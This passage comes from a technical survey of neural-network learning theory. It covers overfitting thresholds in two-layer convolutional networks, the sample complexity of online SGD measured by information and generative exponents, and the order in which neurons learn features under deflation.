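This bound is the same at every step, so the total increase is at most the bound times the number of steps. The total stays below s_0/2 for a time of order n m σ_0^(2−q) (σ_p √d)^(−q)/η, divided by a power of Λ. This is the memorisation time from before, and the condition on n · SNR^q guarantees that the signal needs at most half that time.

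In the second stage the training loss falls towards ε, which can take much longer, so multiplying a fixed increase by the number of steps would give too weak a bound. The hypothesis is now Ψ ≤ s_0, twice the bound at the start of the stage. The proof uses the fact that g_i is never larger than the loss on example i. A convergence argument for the training loss shows that its sum over the whole stage is at most of order m³/(η|μ|²). Adding up the steps, and using SNR^(−2) ≤ n^(2/q) from the threshold condition, limits the further increase to

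m² n^(2/q) s_0^(q−2) · s_0, up to logarithms and constants.

The upper limit on σ_0 makes the factor in front of the last s_0 smaller than ½, so Ψ stays below s_0, which completes the induction. For example, with q = 3, m = 10, n = 1,000 and s_0 = 10⁻⁵, that factor is about 0.1.

### The plain ReLU

In Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, a separate paper from the parity study discussed earlier, the activation is the plain ReLU. The paper also flips each training label with a small probability p. The threshold becomes

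n|μ|⁴ compared with σ_p⁴ d, or equivalently n · d · SNR⁴ compared with 1.

Well above the threshold, the test error is at most p + exp(−n|μ|⁴/(C σ_p⁴ d)) for a constant C, and no classifier can have a test error below p. Well below the threshold, the test error is at least p + 0.1. The training loss tends to zero in both cases.

The exponent changes because every active ReLU neuron has slope 1, so a starting advantage in signal or noise no longer compounds. Kou and colleagues show that once a neuron responds to a training noise vector of its own class, it keeps responding to it. The signal coefficient and the sum of the noise coefficients therefore grow in a fixed ratio, of order SNR², throughout training.

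A short calculation then recovers the threshold. By the time the network has fitted the training set, each relevant ρ_i is of order 1, up to logarithms, so their sum is of order n and γ is of order n · SNR². On a new input, the signal patch produces a response of that size. The memorised part of the weight vector, Σ_i ρ_i ξ_i/|ξ_i|², has length about √n/(σ_p √d), and its inner product with a new noise vector is therefore about √(n/d). The signal dominates if

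n · SNR² > √(n/d), that is, n · d · SNR⁴ > 1.

For powers above 2, the threshold determines whether the network learns the signal at all. A ReLU network always learns some signal and memorises, and the threshold determines whether the memorised part disturbs predictions on new inputs. In high dimension it disturbs them very little. With n = 1,000 and d = 10¹⁶, the ReLU threshold is an SNR of about 0.00002, compared with 0.1 for q = 3. At an SNR of 0.001, the ReLU network should therefore predict almost perfectly, apart from the flipped labels, while the q = 3 network fails.

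A much simpler method also succeeds there. It adds the two patches of each example, multiplies by the label, and sums over the training set. With correct labels, this gives the vector nμ + Σ_i y_i ξ_i. Its inner product with a new signal patch has size n|μ|², and its inner product with new noise has size about σ_p² √(nd), so it classifies well when n|μ|⁴ is large compared with σ_p⁴ d, which is also the ReLU threshold. The condition on n · SNR^q therefore reflects a weakness of training with a steep activation, and the data may contain enough information to classify well even when n · SNR^q is far too small for that training to succeed.

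Flipped labels make the proof harder because each flipped example pushes γ down instead of up. Kou and colleagues prove that the loss derivatives g_i of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other. An example that the network fits better than another has a smaller derivative, so its noise coefficient grows more slowly and the gap closes. No single flipped example can therefore dominate the gradient, and γ keeps increasing if a large enough majority of the labels are correct.

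### Squared activations and label noise

At q = 2, signal and noise both grow exponentially, the signal at a rate proportional to |μ|²/m and the noise at a rate proportional to σ_p² d/(nm). The ratio of these rates is n · SNR². Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, prove that n · SNR² determines the threshold for a classifier with a quadratic activation. It must be above one constant for their result on one side of the threshold and below another constant for the other, with no logarithmic factors. The same paper trains a related network as a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise that has been added to its inputs. In the diffusion model, signal and noise both grow roughly linearly at first, and training has a stationary point where their ratio is of order n · SNR². The sharp transition therefore depends on the classification objective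 as well as the data.

The number of samples needed also depends on the optimiser. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, study a network with squared ReLU activation below the n · SNR² threshold. Ordinary gradient descent brings the training loss to any chosen ε but leaves a test error of at least 0.24. Label noise gradient descent flips each training label with a small probability, drawing new flips at every step. The flips keep the noise coefficients below a constant, while the signal, which all the examples share, continues to grow exponentially. The training loss never becomes small, but the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²).

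When the signal is weak, label-noise training needs more steps instead of more examples. For comparable settings of the two methods, Huang and colleagues find that it takes longer by a factor of about 1/(n · SNR²). They also compare it with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. An earlier analysis had shown that this method also suppresses memorisation, but the analysis required a signal of at least constant length, up to logarithmic factors, and the method takes two gradient computations per step. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise, label-noise training outperformed ordinary gradient descent, and its advantage grew as the image noise increased.

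Label errors that stay fixed throughout training have a different effect. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a plain ReLU network with n · SNR² of constant order and a constant fraction of wrong labels. At the end of the first stage of training, every signal coefficient is larger than every positive noise coefficient, and the network assigns all the training examples to their true classes, including the mislabelled ones. Later, as the training loss converges, the network memorises a constant fraction of the wrong labels, and the test error rises to at least half the smaller of the two classes' label-flipping rates. Stopping at the end of the first stage avoids this.

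That result differs from the ReLU theorem of Kou and colleagues, in which a network can memorise wrong labels without harm, because the two assume different test data. In *On the Role of Label Noise*, each test input contains a noise vector from the training set plus new noise, to model irrelevant features that recur. Memorised noise does much more damage when it reappears in test inputs.

### Correlated noise

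Backgrounds in real images also recur in a weaker sense, since images of the same class tend to vary in similar ways. In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) model the noise in each class k as A_k ζ, where ζ has independent entries and the matrix A_k sets the correlations. When two balanced classes share one matrix A, the sum of the squared entries of AᵀA replaces the dimension d in the ReLU threshold. For uncorrelated noise this sum is essentially d, which recovers the earlier result.

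Their theorem also gives a second way for the network to predict well. If the noise in class k is much more strongly correlated within the class than with the noise of other classes, memorising it helps to classify atypical examples of class k. Overfitting is harmful only if both the signal and this class-specific correlation are weak. Xu and Chen use this result to explain why practitioners rarely see harmful overfitting in large networks, even though earlier theorems predict it whenever the noise is strong enough. Adding examples of other classes weakens the guarantee for atypical examples of class k, because the network then memorises more of the other classes' noise.

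*Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, an October 2026 paper on classifiers that combine several kinds of input, makes a more general objection to a single SNR. It defines an effective SNR for the fitted classifier, which depends on how the covariance of the inputs transmits signal and noise. Adding a source of input can lower this effective SNR even if it makes the label easier to predict in principle. In the patch model, the two measures are closely linked because the noise has the same strength in every direction perpendicular to μ.

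### How far the threshold is a prediction

The conditions on the dimension are severe. The table ignores constants and logarithms and takes m = 10 and n = 1,000.

| Result | Activation | Threshold | Dimension required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | ReLU to the power 3 | n · SNR³ | m⁴n⁴ = 10¹⁶ |
| Han and colleagues | Square | n · SNR² | m⁵n⁷ = 10²⁶ |
| Huang and colleagues | Squared ReLU | n · SNR² | n² = 10⁶ |
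| Kou and colleagues | ReLU | n · d · SNR⁴ | n² = 10⁶ |

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. With ten neurons of each sign, the cubic theorem would apply to a training set of at most about two such photographs. The condition d ≥ n² would allow about 390.

In high dimension, the signal can also be strong even when the SNR is low. With d = 10¹⁶ and noise of standard deviation 1 per coordinate, an SNR of 0.1 means that μ has length 10⁷. Along the direction μ/|μ|, the signal is ten million times as large as the noise in a typical coordinate. The noise patch is longer than μ only because it has so many coordinates, and the averaging rule above would succeed with a single example.

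The logarithms also hide large numbers. For q = 3, m = 10, n = 1,000, s_0 = 10⁻⁵ and a failure probability of 0.1, with the one remaining constant set to 1, the explicit conditions in the proofs of Cao and colleagues require an SNR above about 14 for the first theorem and below about 0.004 for the second. Neither theorem applies at the estimated threshold of 0.1, which lies between these values. Part of the gap comes from steps chosen for convenience. For instance, the proof bounds the signal's growth from below by an exponential, which introduces a factor of about 13 that the escape-time formula would avoid.

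Cao and colleagues defend the dimension condition as ensuring that the network has far more capacity than the data require, and note that analyses of linear models make similar assumptions. They need n and m to be only as large as a power of log d. In that range, standard generalisation bounds of order 1/√n give almost no information, while their bound is very small. The condition is only sufficient, so training may still succeed if the bound on the cross terms fails.

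Simulations partly support this defence in the ReLU case. Kou and colleagues trained networks with n = 20, ten neurons of each sign and d between 100 and 1,100. With |μ| = 5, d = 100 and 10% of labels flipped, the test error reached the optimal 0.1 while the training loss approached zero. This d is below n² = 400, so the result held outside the theorem's range.

*Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) weakens the condition further, needing d only of order n. Earlier proofs needed d of order n² log n or more to make the training inputs nearly perpendicular. The 2024 result applies to networks whose activation keeps a small slope on negative inputs, trained on the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for examples classified with enough margin. Xu and Chen's theorem replaces the condition on d with one on the noise covariance. If the noise has equal strength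 along k directions and none elsewhere, k must be at least of order n², however many pixels the input has. This can be stricter than a condition on d. For example, if the noise in digit images varied along only 15 directions, the theorem would allow about three training examples. It also requires more than ten neurons per training example.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes that almost all the neural-network results on benign overfitting still need d to be well above n, and that a fixed dimension is often more realistic. The papers with weaker conditions also do not confirm the original threshold, because they changed the activation or the loss as well, and the threshold changed with the ReLU. For q = 3 at ordinary dimensions, n · SNR³ is supported by a comparison of two times, not by a theorem. Its scaling is the easiest part to test. Halving the SNR should multiply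 the number of examples at the transition by about eight, whatever the constants are.

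## How many fresh samples online training needs

With a fixed training set, neurons could memorise the noise in individual examples. Online SGD uses each example once, so memorising one doesn't help, and the number of examples equals the number of steps. If the inputs are Gaussian with no separate noise patch, the difficulty is at the random start, when a neuron's overlap with a feature is only about 1/√d and the average gradient towards the feature is much weaker than the random error in a single example's gradient. The number of samples needed depends on how long the average gradient takes to outweigh this error.

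### The information exponent

After the constant h_0 = 1, the first few scaled Hermite polynomials are t, (t² − 1)/√2 and (t³ − 3t)/√6. Any function h of a standard Gaussian variable t with a finite average square is a weighted sum of them,

h = Σ_j c_j h_j, with c_j = E[h(t) h_j(t)].

The information exponent k is the lowest degree j ≥ 1 for which c_j is not zero. It is the q in the growth law for the overlap. It equals 1 for the ReLU and the sigmoid, 2 for t² and |t|, and 4 for the polynomial h_4 in the running example. Subtracting a multiple of t from a function can change its exponent. The exponent of t³ is 1 because its Hermite expansion includes the term 3t, but the exponent of t³ − 3t is 3.

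To see how k affects the gradient, take one neuron of unit length with output h(w̄ · x), a target h(v · x), and their overlap u = w̄ · v. The Hermite identity gives the population loss

L = Σ_j c_j² (1 − u^j), so −dL/du = Σ_j j c_j² u^(j−1).

For small u, the gradient towards the feature is therefore close to k c_k² u^(k−1). At d = 1,000, a typical starting overlap is u = 0.03, so the factor u^(k−1) is 0.03 for k = 2, 0.001 for k = 3 and 0.00003 for k = 4.

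*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defines the exponent as the degree of the first nonzero term in the expansion of the loss L around u = 0. The exponent then depends on the network as well as the target. If the neuron's activation has coefficients b_j that differ from the target's, b_j c_j replaces c_j², and only degrees that appear in both functions count. For example, a linear neuron trained on the target t² − 1 has a population loss that does not depend on u, so it never finds the feature. If the first nonzero product b_j c_j is negative and its degree is even, the gradient pushes the overlap back towards zero.

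### Drift, noise and the largest safe step

Ben Arous and colleagues analyse online SGD that rescales the weight vector to length 1 after each step. Up to constants, one step of size η changes the overlap by

ηc u^(k−1) + ηZ − η² d u, with c = k c_k².

The first term is the drift, the effect of the population gradient. The second is noise, where Z is the current example's gradient minus the population gradient, measured along v. Z has mean zero regardless of the earlier steps because the example is new, and its variance stays below a constant C. The third term comes from rescaling the weight vector. An example's gradient has a random error of constant size in each of d coordinates, so every step lengthens the vector slightly, and restoring its length shrinks the overlap.

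For k = 4 and d = 1,000, the drift at the start is about 0.0001η, while the noise is of order η, so a single step carries almost no information about the feature. But the drift always has the same sign, so over T steps the total drift grows in proportion to T, while the total noise grows only like √T.

To make this precise, let S_t be the total noise η(Z_1 + … + Z_t). Since each Z has mean zero given the past, the cross terms in the variance vanish, and S_T has variance at most Cη²T. Doob's inequality then bounds the largest value reached at any time up to T. Apart from a constant factor,

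P(max |S_t| ≥ λ, over t ≤ T) ≤ Cη²T/λ².

Applying Chebyshev's inequality at each step separately and adding up the failure probabilities would give a bound about T times worse. The noise must not cancel the starting overlap, so λ has to be a fraction of 1/√d. This requires η²T to be well below 1/d.

The number of steps follows from the escape time. For k > 2 the growth law gives an escape time of order d^((k−2)/2), and each step advances time by η, so T is of order d^((k−2)/2)/η. Substituting this into the noise condition gives

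η ≲ d^(−k/2), and therefore T ≈ d^(k−1).

The rescaling gives the same limit on η, because ηd u must stay below u^(k−1) from the start. With larger steps, the noise can overwhelm the starting overlap, while smaller steps use more examples than necessary. Ignoring constants, k = 4 and d = 1,000 give a step size of about 10⁻⁶ and require about 10⁹ examples. For k = 6 and the same d, the number of examples rises to about 10¹⁵. With k = 2, the overlap grows exponentially and training needs on the order of d log d examples. With k = 1, it needs on the order of d.

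Ben Arous and colleagues prove that, for k of at least 3, online SGD succeeds once the number of examples exceeds d^(k−1) by somewhat more than a factor of (log d)². They also prove that with far fewer than d^(k−1) examples, the overlap stays close to zero if the step size satisfies the noise condition. Even with steps as large as order 1/d, their argument rules out success below about d^(k/2) examples.

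Once the overlap reaches a constant, training needs only about d more examples, so for k ≥ 2 nearly all the data goes into the initial search. In simulations with d = 3,000 and the target t³ − 3t, runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 converged within 1.5 million examples and stayed close to the path predicted by the population loss. Runs from random starts received 90 million examples, and their paths differed widely during the search.

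### Why competing neurons require smaller steps

The proof for a single neuron does not predict that path either, because it shows only that the overlap stays above half its starting value plus a fixed fraction of the accumulated drift. This determines the escape time up to a constant factor, which is enough to estimate how many samples training needs but not to tell which of two neurons escapes first.

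In the running example, the squared overlaps of neurons 1 and 3 with v_1 start at 2.5/d and 1.5/d. Most of the noise accumulates while s is still near its starting value, so it acts much like a change in that value. If the noise can change each starting value by 50%, neuron 1 may behave as if it had started at 1.25/d and neuron 3 as if it had started at 2.25/d, in which case neuron 3 would escape first. The order is certain only if the changes stay below 25%.

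Ren and colleagues therefore require the total noise to be smaller than the starting value times the winner's relative lead δ. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, the noise in one step of s has variance of order η²s. Its sum over T steps has typical size η√(T/d), which must be below δ/d. Since T is of order d/(ηa) for a feature of strength a, the step size and the number of samples become

η ≲ δ²a/d² and T ≈ d³/(δ²a²).

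The step size shrinks with the square of the lead because halving the permitted noise means cutting its variance to a quarter. With d = 10,000, a = 0.8 and δ = 0.4, training needs about 10¹³ samples, roughly six times as many as it would without the factor δ². With the worst-case lead of 0.013% for ten neurons and two features, it would need about 60 million times as many instead of six.

The same reasoning applies when two features compete for one neuron. The lead is then the relative difference between the products a·s. A feature the network is not meant to learn imposes a weaker condition. Its overlaps only have to stay small until the last chosen feature has escaped, so the step size depends on the weakest chosen feature rather than on the weakest feature in the target.

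### Induction when the steps are random

The variance of the noise in s is proportional to s, so bounding the noise requires an upper bound on s, which is part of what has to be proved. The induction for the population loss handled this circularity by assuming all the bounds up to iteration t. With random steps, we can't simply condition on the bounds holding throughout training. That event depends on future examples, so Z may no longer have mean zero once we condition on it, and Doob's inequality would not apply.

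Ren and Lee (2024), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, avoid this with an argument they call stochastic induction. Its simplest version concerns a quantity X with exponential growth,

X_(t+1) = (1 + α)X_t + ξ_(t+1) + Z_(t+1),

where ξ is a small error and Z is noise with mean zero given the past. Without these two terms, X would follow x_t = (1 + α)^t x_0. The lemma assumes bounds on ξ and Z only at times when X_t is within 50% of x_t, and concludes that with high probability X_t stays within 50% throughout.

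The proof stops the process the first time X leaves this range and sets all later errors and noise to zero. Whether to stop at time t depends only on what has happened by then, so the noise in the stopped process still has mean zero given the past. The bounds on ξ and Z now hold at every step. Dividing the recursion by (1 + α)^t turns it into x_0 plus a sum of small terms, and Doob's inequality shows that this sum is unlikely to exceed x_0/2. The stopped process therefore stays in the range with high probability, and whenever it does, it is identical to the original process.

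With Doob's inequality, the permitted noise variance is proportional to the allowed failure probability. Ren and Lee replace it with a version of Freedman's inequality, which also uses the fact that very large values of Z are rare. The permitted variance then depends only logarithmically on the failure probability, which helps when the bound must hold for many neurons and features at once.

When the growth power is above 1, the lemma compares X with a noiseless sequence that starts at x_0/2 and shows that X stays above it. Small differences grow quickly under such a law, so X may become much larger than the sequence, and noise that is small compared with X can then be large compared with the sequence. Ren and Lee therefore reset the sequence to X/2 whenever X reaches four times the sequence's current value. Each reset at least doubles the sequence, so the conditions on the noise only become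 easier to satisfy.

They use these lemmas to study the case that Ren and colleagues set aside, in which h has a degree-2 term. Suppose its higher-degree terms start at degree L and the P features have equal strength. The degree-2 term pulls each neuron equally towards all the features. This moves the neuron into the space the features span but barely changes the ratios between its overlaps with them. The largest squared overlap is then of order 1/P instead of 1/d, so the higher-degree terms can separate the features much sooner. The total is about d P^(L−1) samples, compared with P d^(L−1) without the degree-2 term. For d = 1,000, P = 10 and L = 4, that is 10⁶ instead of 10¹⁰. With several features, the lowest degree alone therefore doesn't determine the sample count. The result requires equal strengths, because otherwise the degree-2 term turns every neuron towards the strongest feature.

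### Methods that need fewer samples

The count d^(k−1) applies to one algorithm, and a faster one may exist for the same data. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this count with a signal-to-noise calculation. At a random start, the expected gradient has a squared component of about d^(−(k−1)) along the feature. Averaging the gradient over n fresh examples leaves random error with a squared length of about d/n. The squared overlap between the averaged gradient and the feature is therefore about n d^(−k), which exceeds 1/d, the value for a random vector, only when n is above d^(k−1).

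A single step learns the feature only if the squared overlap is of constant size, which requires n of order d^k. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, prove that this many samples are necessary and sufficient for one large gradient step to learn the feature. They point out that the step can still take less time than online SGD, because many machines can compute the average in parallel. They also compare both methods with SGD on a smoothed loss, which needs only about d^(k/2) samples. This sample count matches a lower bound for algorithms that use the labels only through their average products with functions of the input.

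Online SGD is one of these algorithms, because at the start of training each gradient is proportional to the label y. For y = t³ − 3t with t = v · x, the average of y·t is zero, so a gradient proportional to y has, on average, no component along v until the neuron overlaps with v. The average of y³·t is 324, so using y³ instead of y would give an information exponent of 1.

Reusing a batch has this effect without any explicit change to the labels. Suppose a neuron takes a step of size η on an example (x, y). Its inner product with x becomes

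w · x + η y σ′(w · x)|x|², where |x|² is close to d.

A second gradient on the same example contains σ′ evaluated at this new value, so it depends nonlinearly on y. The effect is substantial only if ηd is of constant order. With the online theorem's step size of d^(−k/2), k = 4 and d = 1,000, ηd is 0.001 and the second gradient is almost the same as the first. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) analyses SGD that takes two steps on each example and finds a corresponding phase transition in the learning rate. At small rates, this method needs as many samples as online SGD, but at suitably large rates the number depends on the generative exponent.

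The generative exponent g is the lowest information exponent obtainable by applying a fixed function to the labels. It is at most 2 for any polynomial, for example 1 for h_3 and 2 for h_4, but it is 4 for t² exp(−t²). According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work had shown that two-layer networks trained with reused batches can learn polynomials of a single direction from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors.

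In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) extend the comparison to wide networks, where the width, the number of samples and the dimension grow in proportion. They freeze the output weights and take two gradient steps on the correlation loss. The first step moves the weights along the average of y_i x_i over the batch. The inner product of this average with a training input x_i contains the term (d/n)y_i, a memorised copy of that example's label. If the second step reuses the batch, this term produces the higher powers of y. For the target t³ − 3t, the inner product of one of the new directions with the feature then converges to 324(d/n)². With a fresh second batch, the memorised term is absent and the inner product converges to zero.

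The new direction appears only if the steps are large enough. For step sizes N^α and N^β, where N is the width and both exponents are below ½, the second step adds β/(½ − α) new directions, rounded down, up to a limit set by the degree of the activation. The cubic target requires two new directions. In a simulation with 40,000 examples, 14,000 input dimensions, 20,000 neurons, α = 0.3 and β = 0.4, a leading direction of the weight matrix aligned with the feature when the batch was reused, but not when the second batch was fresh. At this stage, every neuron moves along the new direction by an amount proportional to the cube of its output weight.

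Chen and colleagues go beyond polynomials with a modified gradient algorithm for learning a single feature. It transforms the labels, possibly through batch reuse, and perturbs the weights to strengthen the signal. The algorithm needs about d^(g/2) samples, or d if that is larger. In their experiment with t² exp(−t²), where g = 4, the number of samples needed grew roughly like d², as predicted.

If the feature direction has only k_0 nonzero coordinates, with k_0 well below √d, a version of the perturbation designed for sparse directions reduces the number of samples needed to about k_0^g. Both counts match lower bounds for algorithms that use approximate averages over the data, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10⁶, g = 4 and k_0 = 100, sparsity reduces the count from 10¹² to 10⁸. The algorithm is designed to exploit sparsity, so the result does not imply that ordinary online SGD benefits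 in the same way.

The next table gives these counts for a single feature with h = h_4, where k = 4 and g = 2, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Method | Samples | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One large step (Dandi and colleagues) | d^k | 10¹² |
| Online SGD (Ben Arous and colleagues) | d^(k−1) | 10⁹ |
| SGD on a smoothed loss | d^(k/2) | 10⁶ |
| Modified algorithm (Chen and colleagues) | d^(g/2), at least d | 1,000 |
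| Its sparse version, with k_0 = 10 | k_0^g | 100 |

### A threshold when samples are proportional to the dimension

Once the sample count is of order d, the constant factor matters. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate a threshold on n/d for a two-layer network trained by full-batch gradient descent, which reuses the same n examples at every step. Gradient descent updates only the input weights. The numbers of features and neurons stay fixed while n and d grow in proportion.

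They divide the space spanned by the features into easy and hard directions. A direction is hard if knowing the label and the input's components along the easy directions doesn't change the expected value of the input's component along that direction. In the running example both features are hard, because h_4 is even, which makes the label the same for x and −x. In a target that treats two features symmetrically, the sum v_1 + v_2 is typically easy and the difference v_1 − v_2 is hard, so a neuron must move along a hard direction to align with one of the two features.

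In Montanari and Wang's account, training has two phases. In the first, the gradient is large, and the network learns the easy directions in a number of steps that does not depend on d. They prove that the weights remain nearly perpendicular to the hard directions during this phase. The gradient then becomes small, and how the weights move next depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If n/d is above the threshold, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions. The loss curves downwards along that eigenvector, so a small component of the weights along it should grow exponentially. Starting from about 1/√d, it would reach constant size in a time of order log d. Below the threshold, no eigenvector overlaps substantially with the hard directions.

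The simplest example has the target t², a single neuron with a smooth version of the ReLU as its activation, and a random start. The calculated threshold for gradient descent is n/d ≈ 6.0. The best spectral method, which estimates the feature from the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, needs only n/d above 0.5, and researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do better. At d = 4,000, these thresholds are 24,000 and 2,000 examples. In simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000, the success rate of gradient descent rose near the predicted threshold. Starting from the spectral estimate instead of a random vector reduced the required number of examples about fivefold.

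In wide networks, the relevant part of the Hessian splits approximately into one block per neuron, and each block has its own threshold. The network's threshold is the lowest of these. Neurons with different biases or output weights can have different thresholds, which suggests that just above the lowest one, only some neurons have a useful direction to follow. The thresholds also depend on the loss, the learning rate and the starting weights.

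In online SGD, the drift towards the feature exists from the first step, and every further step uses new data. The theorem gives the number of examples needed for this drift to overcome the noise. With a fixed training set, the number of examples determines whether a useful direction of negative curvature exists, and further passes over the data give gradient descent time to follow it. One such run, with d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, had two stages. The training loss fell first, while the test loss and the neuron's overlap with the feature hardly changed. Later the overlap rose to nearly 1, and the test loss dropped to meet the training loss.

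Montanari and Wang prove the threshold for the Hessian after any fixed, sufficiently large number of steps, in the limit of large n and d. A heuristic argument and these simulations support, but do not prove, the hypothesis that gradient descent then follows the negative direction over a time that grows with log d. By contrast, the online theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues covers the overlap's whole path from its random start to a value close to 1.

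## Learning several features in turn

Once a neuron has fitted one of several features, deflation removes that feature's pull on the other neurons. This lets a network learn many features with few spare neurons. It also explains why the loss often falls in steps.

### Deflation

The idea comes from tensor decomposition. The notation v^⊗4 means the four-dimensional array with entries v_i v_j v_k v_l. The task is to recover the directions v_p and the strengths a_p from the sum T* = Σ_p a_p v_p^⊗4. A standard algorithm finds the single term that fits best, subtracts it, and repeats on what is left.

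In *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition*, Ge, Ren and colleagues (2021) asked whether gradient flow does the same when the model has more terms than it needs. Their model is T = Σ_j |w_j|² w̄_j^⊗4, and their loss is half the sum of squared entries of T − T*. The inner product of u^⊗4 and v^⊗4 is (u · v)⁴, so this loss equals the population loss of the tied network when h is the fourth Hermite polynomial.

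In the experiments, plain gradient descent fitted five perpendicular features one after another, from strongest to weakest. The theorem covers a modified version that runs in epochs, each aimed at weaker features than the one before. In the middle of each epoch, the algorithm replaces every component that is still small with a new random one. Without this step, the small components would enter each epoch with overlaps that depend on all earlier training. The algorithm also adds a small weight penalty. With these changes, it recovers T* to accuracy ε in about log(d/ε) epochs.

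Ren and colleagues need neither the restarts nor the penalty, because the squared loss already includes the subtraction. Once a winning neuron w has aligned with feature p, the squared overlap s_kp of another neuron k with that feature follows, while it is small,

ds_kp/dt ≈ 8(a_p − |w|²) s_kp².

The pull therefore vanishes as |w|² approaches a_p. Training both layers together lets |w|² grow to that value without a separate stage. A neuron in the tied network becomes large only after it has aligned, so it subtracts its own feature with little effect on the others. The theorem requires each winner's misalignment, 1 − s, to be well below 1/d, because an error perpendicular to the feature in a large neuron would affect all the other neurons.

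The correlation loss has no such mechanism. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2024) prove in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* that if the features are perpendicular and equally strong, each neuron trained on this loss converges to its nearest feature, whatever the other neurons do. About k log k neurons are then enough to find all k features. When the strengths differ, a neuron tends towards the feature with the largest product of strength and squared overlap. A weak feature is therefore learned only if some neuron starts unusually close to it and far from every stronger feature. Such neurons are rare, which is why the layerwise analysis mentioned earlier needed such a large width.

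### The selection rule

For the fourth Hermite polynomial, neuron k would escape along feature q at time 1/(8a_q s_kq), so the pair with the largest product a_q s_kq comes first. Ren and colleagues use this to predict from the starting weights which neuron will learn each feature. They match the neuron and feature with the largest product, remove both, and repeat with the rest.

The two-neuron example from before had one feature of strength 1. Now add a second feature of strength 0.5 and a third neuron.

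| | s with v_1 | s with v_2 | Product for v_1 | Product for v_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

The largest product is 0.005, so neuron 1 learns feature 1 near time 25. Once that neuron and feature are removed, the remaining products are 0.003 and 0.0015. Neuron 2 learns feature 2 near time 1/(8 × 0.003), or about 42. By then, neuron 3's squared overlap with v_2 has only doubled, to about 0.006, and neuron 3 stays unused.

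Neuron 2 ends up aligned with feature 2, but at first its overlap with feature 1 grows faster in relative terms. By time 25, its squared overlap with v_1 has grown fivefold, to 0.02, and its squared overlap with v_2 has grown 2.5-fold, to 0.015. If feature 1 kept its pull, neuron 2 would align with it at about time 31, and feature 2 would not be learned until neuron 3 aligned with it at about time 83. With deflation, neuron 2 learns feature 2 in roughly half that time.

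The overlap of neuron 2 with v_2 grows from the beginning of training rather than only after feature 1 is learned. The network therefore learns the second feature at time 42, not at 25 + 42.

These times ignore how long a neuron takes to grow after aligning. If all squared lengths start at 10⁻⁸, neuron 1 reaches half its final size at about time 30, when neuron 2's squared overlap with v_1 is already near 0.07. Neuron 2 still turns to feature 2, passing s = 0.5 at about time 44 and reaching half its final size at about time 53. The loss drops from its initial 0.625 to 0.125 around time 30, and to nearly zero around time 53.

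The outcome changes when the squared lengths are 10⁻¹². As in the one-feature example, neuron 2 finishes turning towards v_1 before neuron 1 is large enough to stop it. Neuron 2's overlap with v_2 drops sharply as it turns, so neuron 3 learns feature 2 instead, near time 83. The selection rule fails here because d is small; in high dimension, the gaps between escape times are much longer than the time neurons take to grow.

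### The row, column and threshold gaps

To prove that the rule predicts the winners, Ren and colleagues arrange the products in a grid with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature, ordered so that the selected pairs lie on the diagonal. Let P be the number of features in the target and P* the number that the network is meant to learn. Each gap in the table is a relative lead that a selected pair must have at the start.

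| Gap | What it compares | What it keeps small | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | A winner's product for its own feature, with its products for features not yet taken | The winner's overlaps with those other features | Neuron 1: 0.005 against 0.001 |
| Column | A winner's squared overlap with its feature, with those of neurons not yet matched | Other neurons' overlaps with that feature, including those of later winners | Feature 1: 0.005 against 0.004; feature 2: 0.006 against 0.003 |
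| Threshold | The last winner's product, with every product of an unused neuron and an unlearned feature | Unused neurons' overlaps with features beyond the first P* | If P* = 1: 0.005 against 0.003 |

The comparison lemma uses each gap to bound growth. The column gap is needed for a feature only until its winner has fitted it, because deflation then removes the pull toward that feature. The row gap is needed only until the winner has aligned with its feature, because a unit vector along one feature has no overlap with the features perpendicular to it.

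All three gaps exist with high probability because two given products fall within a relative distance δ of each other with probability of order δ, and a union bound covers all the pairs. The row gap involves about mP² comparisons between features within a neuron, while the column gap involves about m²P comparisons between neurons on the same feature. With ten neurons, two features and a failure probability of 0.1, the guaranteed row gap is about 0.4%, thirty times the guaranteed column gap of 0.013%. Adding neurons shrinks the guaranteed column gap faster, so the column gap limits the theorem in wide networks.

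### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Ren and colleagues also covers networks that learn only the first P* selected features, for which a width of order P* log P* is enough, provided it also exceeds a multiple of log P. This width is close to the minimum, since P* features need at least P* neurons. Each winner aligns and reaches its final size within a short interval around its predicted escape time. All unused neurons keep a squared norm of at most d^(−C′), where C′ is a large constant, until the last of the P* features has been learned.

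Because of the step-size condition derived earlier, the number of online SGD steps grows as 1/a², where a is the strength of the weakest feature to be learned.

The theorem also shows that the loss stays nearly constant between escapes and drops by a_p²/2 when the network learns feature p.

### Why many sudden drops can look smooth

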